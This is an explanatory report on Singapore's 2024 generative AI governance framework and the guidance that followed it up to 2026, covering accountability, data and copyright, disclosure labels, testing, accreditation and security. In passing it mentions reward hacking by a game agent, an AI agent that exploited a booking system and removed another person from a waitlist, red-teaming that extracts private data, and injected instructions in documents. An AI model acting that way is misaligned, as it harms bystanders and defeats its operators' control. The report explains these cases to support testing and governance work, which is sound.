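# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024)

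## What the framework is and how it was written

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. Two Singaporean bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, published it on 30 May 2024 for governments, companies, researchers and the general public. It covers nine policy areas, called dimensions.

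The framework has no legal force. It contains no penalties, licensing scheme or deadlines, and much of it is worded as suggestion, such as that a form of insurance "could be considered" or that there is "space" for policymakers to set a threshold. IMDA and the Foundation never call the framework "voluntary", but a year earlier IMDA had stated that Singapore "does not currently intend to implement general AI regulation", in an announcement that Microsoft published as *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025), a study of Singapore's AI policy, classes the country's approach as "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government tries to influence how businesses behave without making formal rules. Ordinary law still applies, so a company that mishandles personal data is accountable under the Personal Data Protection Act whether or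 not it follows the framework.

Many of the recommendations are for governments, which makes the document a poor compliance manual. For example, IMDA and the Foundation want policymakers to explain how existing privacy law applies to model training and to decide which models are risky enough to need extra oversight. The recommendations for industry are mainly for model developers, who train the models, and application deployers, who build products on those models or offer such products to users.

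### The institutions behind it

IMDA is a government agency that took its present form in 2016, when Singapore merged its telecommunications, computing and media regulators. It oversees the data protection law, and by statute it must also promote the digital economy. In a note at the back of the framework, the agency says it wears "three concurrent hats": economic developer, regulator and "social leveller", which means it tries to spread access to technology. Allen and colleagues think this dual role of regulator and promoter has probably suited Singapore's habit of making rules by consensus with industry. The agency best placed to police generative AI is therefore also responsible for getting businesses to adopt it, which helps explain why the framework so often pairs trust with room for innovation.

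IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation in June 2023. The Foundation is a wholly owned, not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA (Morgan Lewis, *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI*, 2024). It was set up to gather companies and open-source programmers around AI Verify, a software toolkit for testing AI systems that IMDA had released as a pilot in 2022. When the Foundation launched, the toolkit could test only conventional models that classify things or predict numbers, not generative AI. Seven "premier members" set the Foundation's direction: IMDA itself, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. Some of the companies that the guidance concerns therefore help lead one of the bodies that wrote it.

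Aicadium co-wrote the 2023 discussion paper that preceded the framework. It is the AI centre of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, and sells computer-vision products to industry.

Singapore already had a framework with nearly the same name. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and revised it a year later as the Personal Data Protection Commission's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). The framework offers voluntary advice to organisations that deploy predictive AI at scale, such as a bank that processes loan applications. The advice covers internal governance, human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected.

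### The discussion paper of June 2023

Work on generative AI began in public with *Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance* (2023), a discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium for senior leaders in government and business. They thought that the older principles of AI governance, such as fairness and transparency, still held. But they named six risks that might need new approaches:

- Mistakes and "hallucination". Language models can produce convincing falsehoods with no indication of how uncertain they are. IMDA and Aicadium preferred the word "confabulation", since a model that fills in gaps has no intent to deceive.
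- Privacy and confidentiality. Models can memorise records from their training data and reproduce them on request, a serious matter if the records are medical. Users also give secrets away, as Samsung employees reportedly did when they pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT.
- Disinformation, toxicity and cyber-threats. Researchers at the security firm Check Point used nothing but plain English prompts to produce a complete cyberattack, from the phishing email to the malicious program.
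- Copyright. Developers train models on protected works from the web, and the models can then imitate an artist's style, which copyright law may or may not protect.
- Embedded bias. An image generator responded to "African worker" with people in ragged clothes holding primitive tools, and to "European worker" with happy, affluent ones. Applications built on a biased model can inherit its bias.
- Value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on human goals and values. Designers have to state objectives precisely and often get them wrong. One game-playing agent crashed itself over and over because crashing earned points. With a chatbot the difficulty is to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and neither is easy to define.

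Two features of the technology made these risks harder to govern. Developers increasingly build applications on top of a shared model, so a fault in that model can spread to all of them. The output is also realistic and easy to produce, which makes it harder for people to tell whether what they see is AI-generated.

Prominent AI experts were warning at the time that very powerful AI might threaten human existence. Some wanted a dedicated oversight agency, controls on the largest models and limits on access to computing power. IMDA and Aicadium discussed these warnings in a single box, accepted that someone should monitor the development of very powerful AI, and then turned to the effects of models already in use. Their six policy dimensions reflect that focus and include no licence for large models or cap on computing power. IMDA and Aicadium address the longer-term worry mainly by calling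 for more research into keeping AI under human control.

IMDA and Aicadium were also cautious about legislation. They argued that regulation would be effective only once governments had the capacity to enforce it and the technical tools and standards existed. Those tools and standards did not exist in mid-2023. Each developer used its own benchmarks, and the usual measures of accuracy did not suit creative tasks that have no single right answer. Meanwhile, governments could update existing laws, such as data protection law and sector-specific rules. IMDA and Aicadium also warned that heavy restrictions on open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, could stifle collaboration.

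This is a good argument against making developers pass a safety test that nobody has agreed on. It is weaker against duties that need little new science, such as reporting serious accidents to the authorities. IMDA and Aicadium also did not explain how to tell when the tools were ready, so the argument could justify a long wait. It was not an argument against regulation itself, since IMDA's announcement presented the paper as groundwork for "clear and effective regulation in the future" and described the proposals as useful whether governments adopted them as hard or soft law.

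### From six dimensions to nine

The discussion paper's six dimensions were accountability, data use, model development and deployment, assurance and evaluation, safety and alignment research, and generative AI for public good. The draft framework that IMDA and the Foundation released in January 2024 had nine. The table lists the nine and their origins.

| Dimension in the framework | What it is about | Where the idea stood in the discussion paper |
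|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Dividing duties among developers, deployers and cloud providers in advance, and compensating users when things go wrong | Accountability |
| Data | Legal clarity on personal data and copyright material in training, and better datasets | Data use |
| Trusted development and deployment | Common safety practices, a "food label" for models and more systematic evaluation | Model development and deployment; the label was under accountability |
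| Incident reporting | Ways to report weaknesses before they cause harm, and incidents afterwards | No dimension of its own; a passing mention of vulnerability reporting under assurance and evaluation |
| Testing and assurance | Tests by independent third parties, to common standards | Assurance and evaluation |
| Security | Protecting the models themselves from attack | No dimension of its own; a mention of adversarial attacks under safety and alignment research |
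| Content provenance | Watermarks and secure records that show where content came from | Accountability |
| Safety and alignment research and development | Faster research, shared among countries, on keeping AI in line with human intentions | Safety and alignment research |
| AI for public good | Wider access, better public services, training for workers and lower environmental costs | Generative AI for public good |

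Most of the rearrangement came from accountability, which had held three different proposals. The first, a scheme of shared responsibility, stayed there. It was modelled on cloud computing, where the provider and the customer each look after the parts they control. The second was a standard summary of a model's abilities, limits, training data and safeguards, mainly for businesses that build on the model. IMDA and Aicadium compared it to the nutrition label on food. It moved to trusted development and deployment, next to the safety practices and test results it would report. The third, labelling AI-generated content such as pictures and videos for whoever comes across it, became content provenance.

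Incident reporting and security are closer to being new. The cyber-threats in the discussion paper were mostly ones that people create with generative AI, such as malicious code. The security dimension covers attacks on the AI itself, including instructions hidden in ordinary language, which conventional firewalls handle badly.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation included the 2020 framework's practices in the third dimension of the new framework and extended them to generative AI.

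### The consultation

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, presented the draft in Davos on 16 January 2024, and the government invited comments, including from abroad, until 15 March. In an interview that The Star ran as *Singapore seeks international feedback on new governance framework for generative AI* (2024), Teo argued that AI governance could not be done only at the level of a single country, and that in so young a field "somebody has to offer something, put it on the table". She said organisations were still experimenting with generative AI, and governance would mostly mean setting general principles until it became clear which uses would spread. She expected sectors such as finance and healthcare to work out their own versions, as they had after 2019.

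In the final text, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation thank 85 respondents by name: 37 companies and other organisations listed as industry, 29 government bodies, research institutions and associations, and 19 individuals. The industry list includes several of the largest model developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception. The United States Department of Commerce is the only foreign government body. Four groups represent copyright owners: the Motion Picture Association, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, the Recording Industry Association Singapore and the Copyright Licensing and Administration Society. The consultation was international, but more than half of the named respondents were companies or trade associations.

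The final framework differs little from the draft, which is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). Both versions have the same nine dimensions in the same order, and long stretches of the body text are identical. Most of the edits are clarifications. The draft mentioned concern about the use of copyright material in training, and the final text specifies that the concern is about payment and licensing. A new sentence explains that the information on the "food label" is a baseline for all models, and that developers of advanced or customised models can consider disclosing more. IMDA and the Foundation also added that the principles for reporting AI incidents should fit with existing reporting regimes, and that outside testers need a defined scope as well as a reliable method.

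A few edits shift the emphasis slightly. The draft called for human control of AI to keep pace with potential risks, "including catastrophic risks". The final version refers instead to "present risks", with bias and hallucination as examples, and "future catastrophic risks". The security chapter lost a sentence about attackers who use prompts to extract sensitive information or a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The final text also adds water to the resources that generative AI consumes. IMDA and the Foundation do not link any of these edits to a particular respondent, so it is hard to tell who prompted them, though one would expect rights holders to ask for the wording on payment and licensing.

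The most consequential addition may be a page at the end, headed "Further Development", where IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation call the framework a first step and acknowledge that more work is needed to give people certainty. They promise to develop "implementation guidelines and resources" with stakeholders. On its web page for the framework, the Foundation says it aims to develop more detailed guidelines and resources under each of the nine dimensions.

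## Responsibility, training data and disclosure

When a chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, at least three companies may be involved: one that trained the model, one that built the application, and one that rents out the computers it runs on. The framework's accountability dimension covers which of them should have prevented the harm and who should compensate the customer.

### Dividing responsibility

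IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation want companies to settle most questions of responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under their rule, whoever can prevent a problem is responsible for preventing it. Like the discussion paper, they use cloud computing as the model, where Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft tell customers in advance which security measures each side will take. By 2024, cloud companies had begun to extend these schemes to AI, mainly for security, but IMDA and the Foundation want the schemes to cover other safety concerns too.

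The division of responsibility has to vary with the type of model. A deployer that uses a closed model usually sends requests to the developer's servers and can change little. With an open-weights model, such as Llama 2, the deployer downloads the weights and can run and alter the model on its own machines, though it does not get the training code or data. Deployers with more control should have more duties, but the only specific duty the framework gives users of open-weights models is to download them from reputable platforms, since someone may have tampered with a copy from elsewhere.

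IMDA and the Foundation want model developers to lead in dividing duties because they are "most knowledgeable about their own models and how they are deployed". In its comments on the draft, BSA (2024), a business software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Adobe, agreed that developers could lead, but not that they should carry most of the duties. It argued that developers know how they trained a model but "do not have sufficient information about how these models are deployed". If a company uses a system that was not designed for high-risk work to decide who gets a loan, BSA would hold that company responsible for the added risk.

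BSA is right about open-weights models, whose developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Its point is weaker for closed models, because requests pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse. BSA agrees with the framework that duties should follow control, so the disagreement is mostly about facts. The final text did not resolve it. It keeps the phrase about developers' knowledge of deployment, and a footnote leaves the details of the division of responsibility to be "worked out gradually". Singapore's July 2026 guidance on personal data and on chatbots puts the main responsibility on deployers, which is closer to BSA's position.

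No advance agreement will cover every harm, so IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation also discuss safety nets. The first is indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to cover some third-party copyright claims over the use of their AI products. IMDA and the Foundation take this as an implicit admission that developers are responsible for their training data and for how people use their models. That inference may be too strong, since an indemnity also helps to sell the product. IMDA and the Foundation also suggest that governments update liability law so that users can prove damage more easily, and cite two EU directives as examples.

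The last safety net is no-fault insurance, which pays for a loss no matter who caused it, as some motor insurance in the United States does. It would suit cases where a user has clearly suffered harm but cannot show which of several companies caused it. It could also make companies less careful, unless the careless ones paid higher premiums. IMDA and the Foundation do not discuss who would pay, and they say the idea needs further study.

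### Data for training

Much of the web material that developers train on contains personal data, and IMDA and the Foundation want governments to clarify when using that data requires consent. They also see promise in techniques such as anonymisation that let companies train on data without exposing the people in it.

Developers should label their data consistently, clean it and protect it from tampering. For example, someone who knows when a developer will copy Wikipedia can insert falsehoods just beforehand, and the developer will have the false version even if moderators soon correct the page.

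IMDA and the Foundation also propose a larger international pool of trusted datasets. Companies could use these to adapt and compare models, much as drug makers test their products against reference standards. Governments could work with local communities to collect material in languages that have little text online, which would help models reflect more cultures.

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation take no side on copyright. They report that copyright owners want payment, licensing schemes and a right to opt out of legal exceptions for data mining, because they fear that AI will compete with them. Others argue that training does not copy a work's creative expression, and that getting consent from every owner would be impractical. IMDA and the Foundation recommend "open dialogue" among everyone concerned.

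This neutrality is a little odd, because Singapore law already permitted copying for "computational data analysis" under sections 243 and 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 (BSA's letter wrongly gives 233 and 234). The definition includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program (LawPlayer's *§ 243 — Interpretation*, reproduced from the official statutes site). The copier may not use the copy for anything else, and may share it only to verify results or for joint research. Ratmelia (2022), a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that the exception covers commercial use and that no contract can exclude it.

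The main limit is that the copier needs lawful access to the work. Asia IP's *Computational data analysis exception in Singapore’s Copyright Act 2021 a game changer* quotes an official of Singapore's intellectual property office as saying that this rules out getting around a paywall or breaching a database's terms of use to reach the material.

BSA asked the government to keep the exception, arguing that it supports research and innovation and that existing law is enough to deal with AI output that infringes copyright. Rights holders see the exception as a transfer from them to AI companies. *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, a blog post by Stephens, objects most to the rule on contracts, which prevents owners from forbidding unlicensed data mining in their terms.

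A related dispute was over whether AI developers should be allowed to bypass technical access controls to analyse the material behind them. SIIA (2024), an American trade association representing publishers, warned that this would damage existing licensing markets. The government sided with the rights holders. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the decision, reports that officials wanted to preserve the lawful-access rule and encourage licensing of AI training data.

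The result is a compromise that favours developers. An owner can charge for access, but cannot grant access and then forbid the analysis. Owners of works that are free to read have no right to payment, which gives publishers a reason to put more behind paywalls. Some doubt remains about generative AI, because the example in section 243 is a program that learns to recognise images, and a program that produces competing images might raise harder questions. The law may still change, as the Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) includes lawful access among its topics.

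### The personal data guidance of July 2026

The guidance on privacy law that IMDA and the Foundation wanted took two more years. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission had issued guidelines on AI in March 2024, but Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data in AI* (2024) notes that they left out generative AI, which the commission was still studying. The commission published separate guidelines on generative AI on 20 July 2026, after a month of consultation. These are advisory, but they interpret the Personal Data Protection Act, which is binding. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) predicts that they will be important in deciding whether a company has broken the Act.

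A company does not need consent to train on personal data that is "publicly available", meaning that the public can get it with few or no restrictions. The use must still be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate. A paywall or login page does not automatically end the exception. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), companies should consider four things:

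- what the barrier is for, such as making money from the data
- whether it still lets in the public at large or only a particular group
- how many steps it takes to get past it, and how complex they are
- whether the same data is freely available elsewhere

Drew Network Asia's *Singapore* (2026), a guide to the June draft, gives examples of data that the commission considers public despite a barrier, including official registers that charge a fee, news sites that allow a few free articles before asking for payment, and large forums that anyone may join. If it is reasonably arguable that the data is not public, a company that uses it anyway must put its reasoning in writing and show it to the commission on request. The commission advises people who do not want their data scraped to put up digital barriers, which is little help to someone whose details are on a website that somebody else runs.

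The privacy exception does not override copyright law or a website's terms. If a developer's scraper gets around a newspaper's limit on free articles, the names in the articles may count as publicly available personal data, but the developer could still lack the lawful access it needs to copy the articles.

The rules are stricter for data that a company gets from its own users. Under these rules, a company that trains AI models on personal data needs to give an AI-specific notice only if it relies on consent, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026). It should first check whether the law treats consent as given, or whether an exception applies, such as those for research and business improvement. Lee's Straits Times report, *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* (2026), is therefore too broad in saying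 that organisations would have to inform consumers. How many companies need the notice depends largely on how widely companies and the commission read the business improvement exception.

If a company needs consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning, it must state that the purpose includes AI development, and a vague phrase such as "new product development" is not enough. The commission encourages the company to explain what the model does, which types of data it will use and how, and how people can refuse or withdraw consent. The company may choose the format. Lee reports, for example, that a call centre training a model on recordings could update its privacy policy or script.

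A company must not require people to consent to AI training as a condition of service, beyond what is reasonable for providing that service. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) adds that the company must ask for consent again if AI training departs materially from the purpose for which people gave their data. These rules don't apply to properly anonymised data, which falls outside the Act.

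The commission divides responsibility among three roles. Model providers develop models for others to use, system providers build applications for others, and system deployers use the applications. One company can hold several roles. Deployers bear "primary responsibility" for choosing a system that meets their obligations under the Act, and the commission encourages providers to tell them about safeguards. BSA's *Singapore* (2026), a comment on the draft, asks the commission to keep this division.

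People can still ask to see or correct their data after a company has used it for AI. These requests are easy to meet if the data sits in a database that the chatbot searches, and much harder if the model was trained on it. The commission accepts the difficulty but expects companies to take reasonable steps, such as filtering the model's output and removing inaccurate data before the next training run.

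### Food labels and chatbot cards

The third dimension begins with safety practices that were already common in 2024. Developers can fine-tune a model on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) to make its output safer. Deployers should assess the risks of their specific use, and can add filters that block harmful requests or responses. They can also reduce false answers by connecting the model to trusted documents (retrieval-augmented generation) or including a few worked examples in the prompt. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation leave the choice of methods to companies.

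Companies would then report these measures on the "food label", whose seven items are in the table below. If every developer gave the same information, a business could compare models before building on one. But the details that would help a buyer most, such as where the training data came from, are often trade secrets, and disclosing some details of safeguards would help people defeat them. IMDA and the Foundation do not settle how much companies should disclose. They suggest that the industry agree on a minimum, or that governments or third parties help develop one.

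IMDA and the Foundation also suggested that governments be given more information than the public when a model poses high risks, for example to national security. They did not say whether the threshold for this extra oversight should depend on computing power, test results or something else, and the July 2026 guidelines do not set a threshold. When a member of parliament asked about mandatory disclosure for sensitive uses such as healthcare, MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry, replied that IMDA's disclosure guidelines are a voluntary baseline. It said the government would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm might follow and how well existing measures work.

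IMDA released its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* on the same day as the personal data guidance. They introduce the Chatbot Info Card, a single page or pop-up for members of the public who use a chatbot. IMDA compares it to a medicine label. After interviews with local users, IMDA chose four subjects for the card: what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem.

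| Item on the food label (2024) | Nearest equivalent on the Chatbot Info Card (2026) |
|---|---|
| Data used: sources of training data and how the developer processed it | None; the card may name the underlying model |
| Training infrastructure, with environmental impact where possible | None |
| Evaluation results | How the deployer knows its safeguards work; a description is enough, without scores |
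| Mitigations and safety measures | Safeguards against each main risk |
| Risks and limitations | Limitations and remaining risks, plus precautions for users |
| Intended use | What the chatbot can do, what it is not for and any age limits |
| User data protection | What data the deployer collects, who sees it, whether it trains models and how to opt out or delete it |
| None | How to report a problem and what happens next |

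The card leaves out most of what a business would want to know about how the model was made and adds advice that a consumer can act on, which is reasonable for its audience. However, it cannot replace the food label, because a deployer that uses another company's model has to disclose only what is "reasonably available" to it, which is not much if the developer publishes little.

The minimum is also low. IMDA asks for one concrete statement on each of the four subjects, a short safety statement with a link when someone first uses the chatbot, and easy access to the card afterwards. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check important answers is concrete enough, but "We take safety seriously" is not. A four-sentence card could therefore meet the minimum, although IMDA suggests including much more. Lee reports that Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks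 DBS and OCBC planned to introduce cards within a year.

### An example: a retailer's chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer in Singapore builds a chatbot to answer questions about products, deliveries and returns. It downloads an open-weights model, fine-tunes it on past conversations with customers, connects it to the shop's catalogue and runs it on rented cloud servers.

The retailer has most of the responsibility. It is an application deployer under the framework and a system deployer under the personal data guidance. It should get the model from a reputable platform, assess the risks, test the chatbot and add filters. The model developer is responsible for how it trained the model and what it disclosed, but it cannot see or correct the chatbot. The cloud company secures its servers. If it stores conversations on the retailer's behalf, it probably also has the narrower legal duties of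 a "data intermediary", which are to protect the data and not keep it too long.

If a retailer's chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the customer will hold the retailer responsible. If the chatbot reproduces someone's copyrighted text, the retailer may have to face the claim alone, because a model downloaded for free may come without an indemnity.

The retailer can use its own catalogue and returns policy freely. Past conversations are harder to use because they contain personal data. It is simplest to anonymise them properly before fine-tuning. Otherwise the retailer has to find an exception that applies or send customers a specific notice and get their consent, and it must still serve those who refuse. It could also copy furniture reviews from an open forum. The reviewers' names may count as publicly available, and the copyright exception may cover the text if the retailer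 has lawful access and uses the copies only for the analysis. It could not bypass a trade magazine's paywall to copy product tests.

Its card might contain the following:

- **What it is for.** The chatbot answers questions about our products, deliveries and returns. It runs on an open-weights model, which we name here. It cannot approve refunds or tell you whether a wall will hold a shelf.
- **Reliability and safety.** It sometimes gets prices and stock levels wrong. We check a sample of its answers against our catalogue every month. Please confirm the price at checkout.
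- **Your data.** We keep conversations for 90 days. We do not send them to the company that made the model. We use them for training only if you agree, and you can change your mind in your account settings.
- **Problems.** Press "Report" or email us. A member of staff will reply within three working days.

This is more than the minimum. The retailer would not have to describe the model's original training data if the developer had not published that information. The retailer should update the card within a reasonable time if it later lets the chatbot approve refunds by itself.

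## Testing, incidents, security, content provenance, research and public good

A label or card describing an AI system is useful only if someone has tested the system properly, and in 2024 there was still no agreed way to do that.

### Benchmarking and red teaming

Companies test generative AI mainly through benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, testers give a model a fixed set of questions and score its answers. This allows comparisons between models, but only on problems that somebody anticipated. In red teaming, testers act as hostile users and try to make the model misbehave, for example by tricking it into revealing private data. They can find unexpected problems this way, but the results depend on their skill.

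IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation think both methods "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. Most testers focused more on how well a model performed for its users than on the safety of the underlying system. They lacked tools for testing dangerous capabilities and for testing models that handle images or sound as well as text. They also had to adapt many tests to individual models, which made scores hard to compare.

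In October 2023, IMDA and the Foundation recommended a first set of tests for language models in the paper *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations*. The tests cover robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. In the framework, they suggest agreeing on a baseline of required safety tests, with additional tests for particular sectors. For example, a model for medical diagnosis might have to meet a strict accuracy standard.

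### The dispute over outside testing

IMDA and the Foundation also want independent testers to check AI systems, as happens in finance and healthcare. At first these testers would run the same benchmarks as developers. The industry would then agree on common methods and software, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could turn into formal standards. Eventually an accreditation scheme would certify that testers are competent and independent.

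BSA opposed any requirement for outside testing. It argued that technical standards were immature, that outsiders would put trade secrets at risk, and that a team of employees separate from the developers could do the testing. It thought internal testing was "likely to be the more powerful tool" for finding and reducing risks.

In *Proposed Model Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) supported independent testing and called for a consistent global assurance framework, required by regulation or, failing that, demanded by the market. It also wanted IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation to address what to test, as well as how and by whom. A chatbot may depend on another company's model, outside data, a cloud service and human staff, and people may draw different conclusions from the same test result unless they all know which of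 these the test covers.

Both groups had a commercial interest, since BSA's members would have to open their products to outsiders and accountants sell assurance. BSA is right that internal testing avoids the confidentiality problem, and employees can also test more often. But a separate internal team still answers to the same management, so customers have less reason to trust its results. ACCA's point about scope holds whoever does the testing.

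IMDA and the Foundation call outside testing valuable but do not require it. They added a defined scope to the final text, as ACCA wanted, and a phrase about complementing internal testing, which suits BSA, though other respondents may have asked for the same things.

### Project Moonshot

IMDA released the first testing tool, Project Moonshot, in the same week as the framework. It is open-source software that combines benchmarking and red teaming for language models and the applications built on them. IMDA worked with partners including DataRobot, IBM, Singtel and Temasek, according to its press release *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (PR Newswire, 2024).

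A user connects Moonshot to a model and chooses a "cookbook", a bundle of tests on one theme. The tests listed in AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify moonshot* include widely used general benchmarks and specialised ones for medicine and the Tamil language. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety* reports that Singapore's Government Technology Agency contributed a tool for recognising vulgar terms in Singlish, the local form of English. The AI Verify Foundation also built red-teaming modules that generate hostile prompts automatically, because human red teams are hard to scale up.

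Some test results are grades from A to E. In the example in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judges the answers, so the grade depends partly on how well that model judges them.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Moonshot made it easier to run tests, but a hospital or bank still had to work out which tests it needed. In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot to learn how outside testing works in practice. They brought together 17 organisations that deploy generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms (*Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). About half of the 33 came from Singapore.

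The 17 applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that drafts emails for a bank's wealth managers and a system for screening job candidates. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public. Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers.

Standard benchmarks were of limited use. Testers ran them on only five applications, to check for general problems such as toxic content. A public benchmark cannot show whether a chatbot answers correctly from its owner's internal documents, so testers often had to write new questions. In 13 of the 17 cases, they had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

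Testers also learned more when they checked an application's intermediate steps. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. The testing firm Softserve first compared the final output with a medical expert's answers. It then checked whether the model had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline. These extra checks can show where a mistake arose, and Softserve could run them with simple scripts.

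Most testers used language models as judges, because people cannot read thousands of answers. Most also had human experts check the judges' work.

Many tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used a few hundred test cases. That many cases are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. An application that passes 300 independent tests could still have a failure rate of about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, gives in the report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of catching it is only 63%.

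The pilot also provides some evidence on BSA's worry about trade secrets. Limits related to confidentiality, privacy or security caused difficulties in five of the 17 cases, making them a less common problem than the shortage of test data. However, these organisations had agreed to outside testing. The pilot provides evidence about how to test applications, but it doesn't show how safe they were because IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results.

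### The Starter Kit

Participants in the pilot asked for common standards. IMDA had a draft guide ready for consultation when the pilot ended. After feedback from more than 60 companies, it published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and expands on the framework's testing dimension. Companies choose the relevant risks and set pass marks, run the tests, and then decide whether the application is ready for release.

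The draft covered four risks, and IMDA added bias in decisions to the final version. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations.

| Risk | What testers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether the application is accurate in its own field and avoids making things up outside it | Ask a shop's chatbot about a sofa the shop does not sell |
| Bias in decisions | Whether results differ between groups, or change when testers alter one personal detail | Submit the same loan application under a man's name and a woman's name |
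| Undesirable content | What harmful content the application produces, how easily, and whether it refuses harmless requests | Ask for insults about a religion, then ask an ordinary question about it |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data the application reveals, and how easily | Ask for another customer's address |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Whether hostile instructions override the safeguards | Hide an instruction in a document that the application will read |

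IMDA recommends testing the application as a whole and its components, such as filters or document search, particularly when the overall results are poor.

The Starter Kit has common testing methods but no common pass mark. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own because a medical application must be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. This is sensible, but it lets a company choose a low pass mark, so a customer who hears that a chatbot "passed" learns little without knowing what the mark was. Ready-made local tests were also scarce when IMDA published the guide, because it was still developing its benchmarks on Singapore's facts, law and undesirable content.

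In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard based partly on this work. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as a way to make benchmarking and red teaming results easier to reproduce and compare. ISO lists the project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as a technical specification under development. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, is contributing to the project.

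### Accredited testers

The Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026, and on 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed as testers in the pilot. Each accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

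The AI Verify Foundation charges no fee for accreditation. It checks a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and considers its track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. The criteria in the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* do not include independence from the client, although the framework lists independence as one of the two purposes of accreditation. The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later changes.

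On the day it named the five firms, IMDA released a second starter kit, for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent got the booking might have missed this. With the new kit, testers also examine which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.

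### Incident reporting

Tests will miss some faults, so IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation want companies to report problems before and after they cause harm. Software companies already invite outside researchers to look for weaknesses, sometimes for a reward. When a researcher reports one, the company typically has 90 days to fix it and publish the details. IMDA and the Foundation suggest that AI developers do the same. The deadline may be harder to meet for a model, because a flaw can come from its training rather than from code that an engineer can rewrite.

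After an incident, a company might also have to notify the public and the government, depending on the harm and on how far AI was involved. Companies could share reports through a trusted body, as they do in cybersecurity. IMDA and the Foundation say it is "key" to define a severe incident, but they do not define one. They refer to work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and to EU law. Without a definition, a company cannot know whether it should report, for example, dangerous medical advice that a user ignored.

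Two later measures cover parts of this proposal. The Chatbot Info Card of July 2026 shows users how to report a problem to the deployer. In October 2026 IMDA formed a taskforce on AI-enabled cyberattacks, whose members will share information about new attack techniques, according to AsiaOne. Neither measure sets a threshold for severe incidents or requires companies to report them.

### Security

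IMDA and the Foundation want developers to protect the model itself from attacks by building in security at every stage, from design to maintenance. This is harder for generative AI than for ordinary software because the same input can produce different outputs. They also call for input filters tailored to the risks of each field and forensic tools that can find malicious code hidden inside a model.

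The Starter Kit includes tests for hostile prompts and for the filters meant to stop them. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has guidelines on securing AI systems. In October 2025 it drafted an addendum on agents and opened it to public comment until the end of December (CSA, 2025). The new taskforce, which has more than 20 members from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI, expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

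### Content provenance

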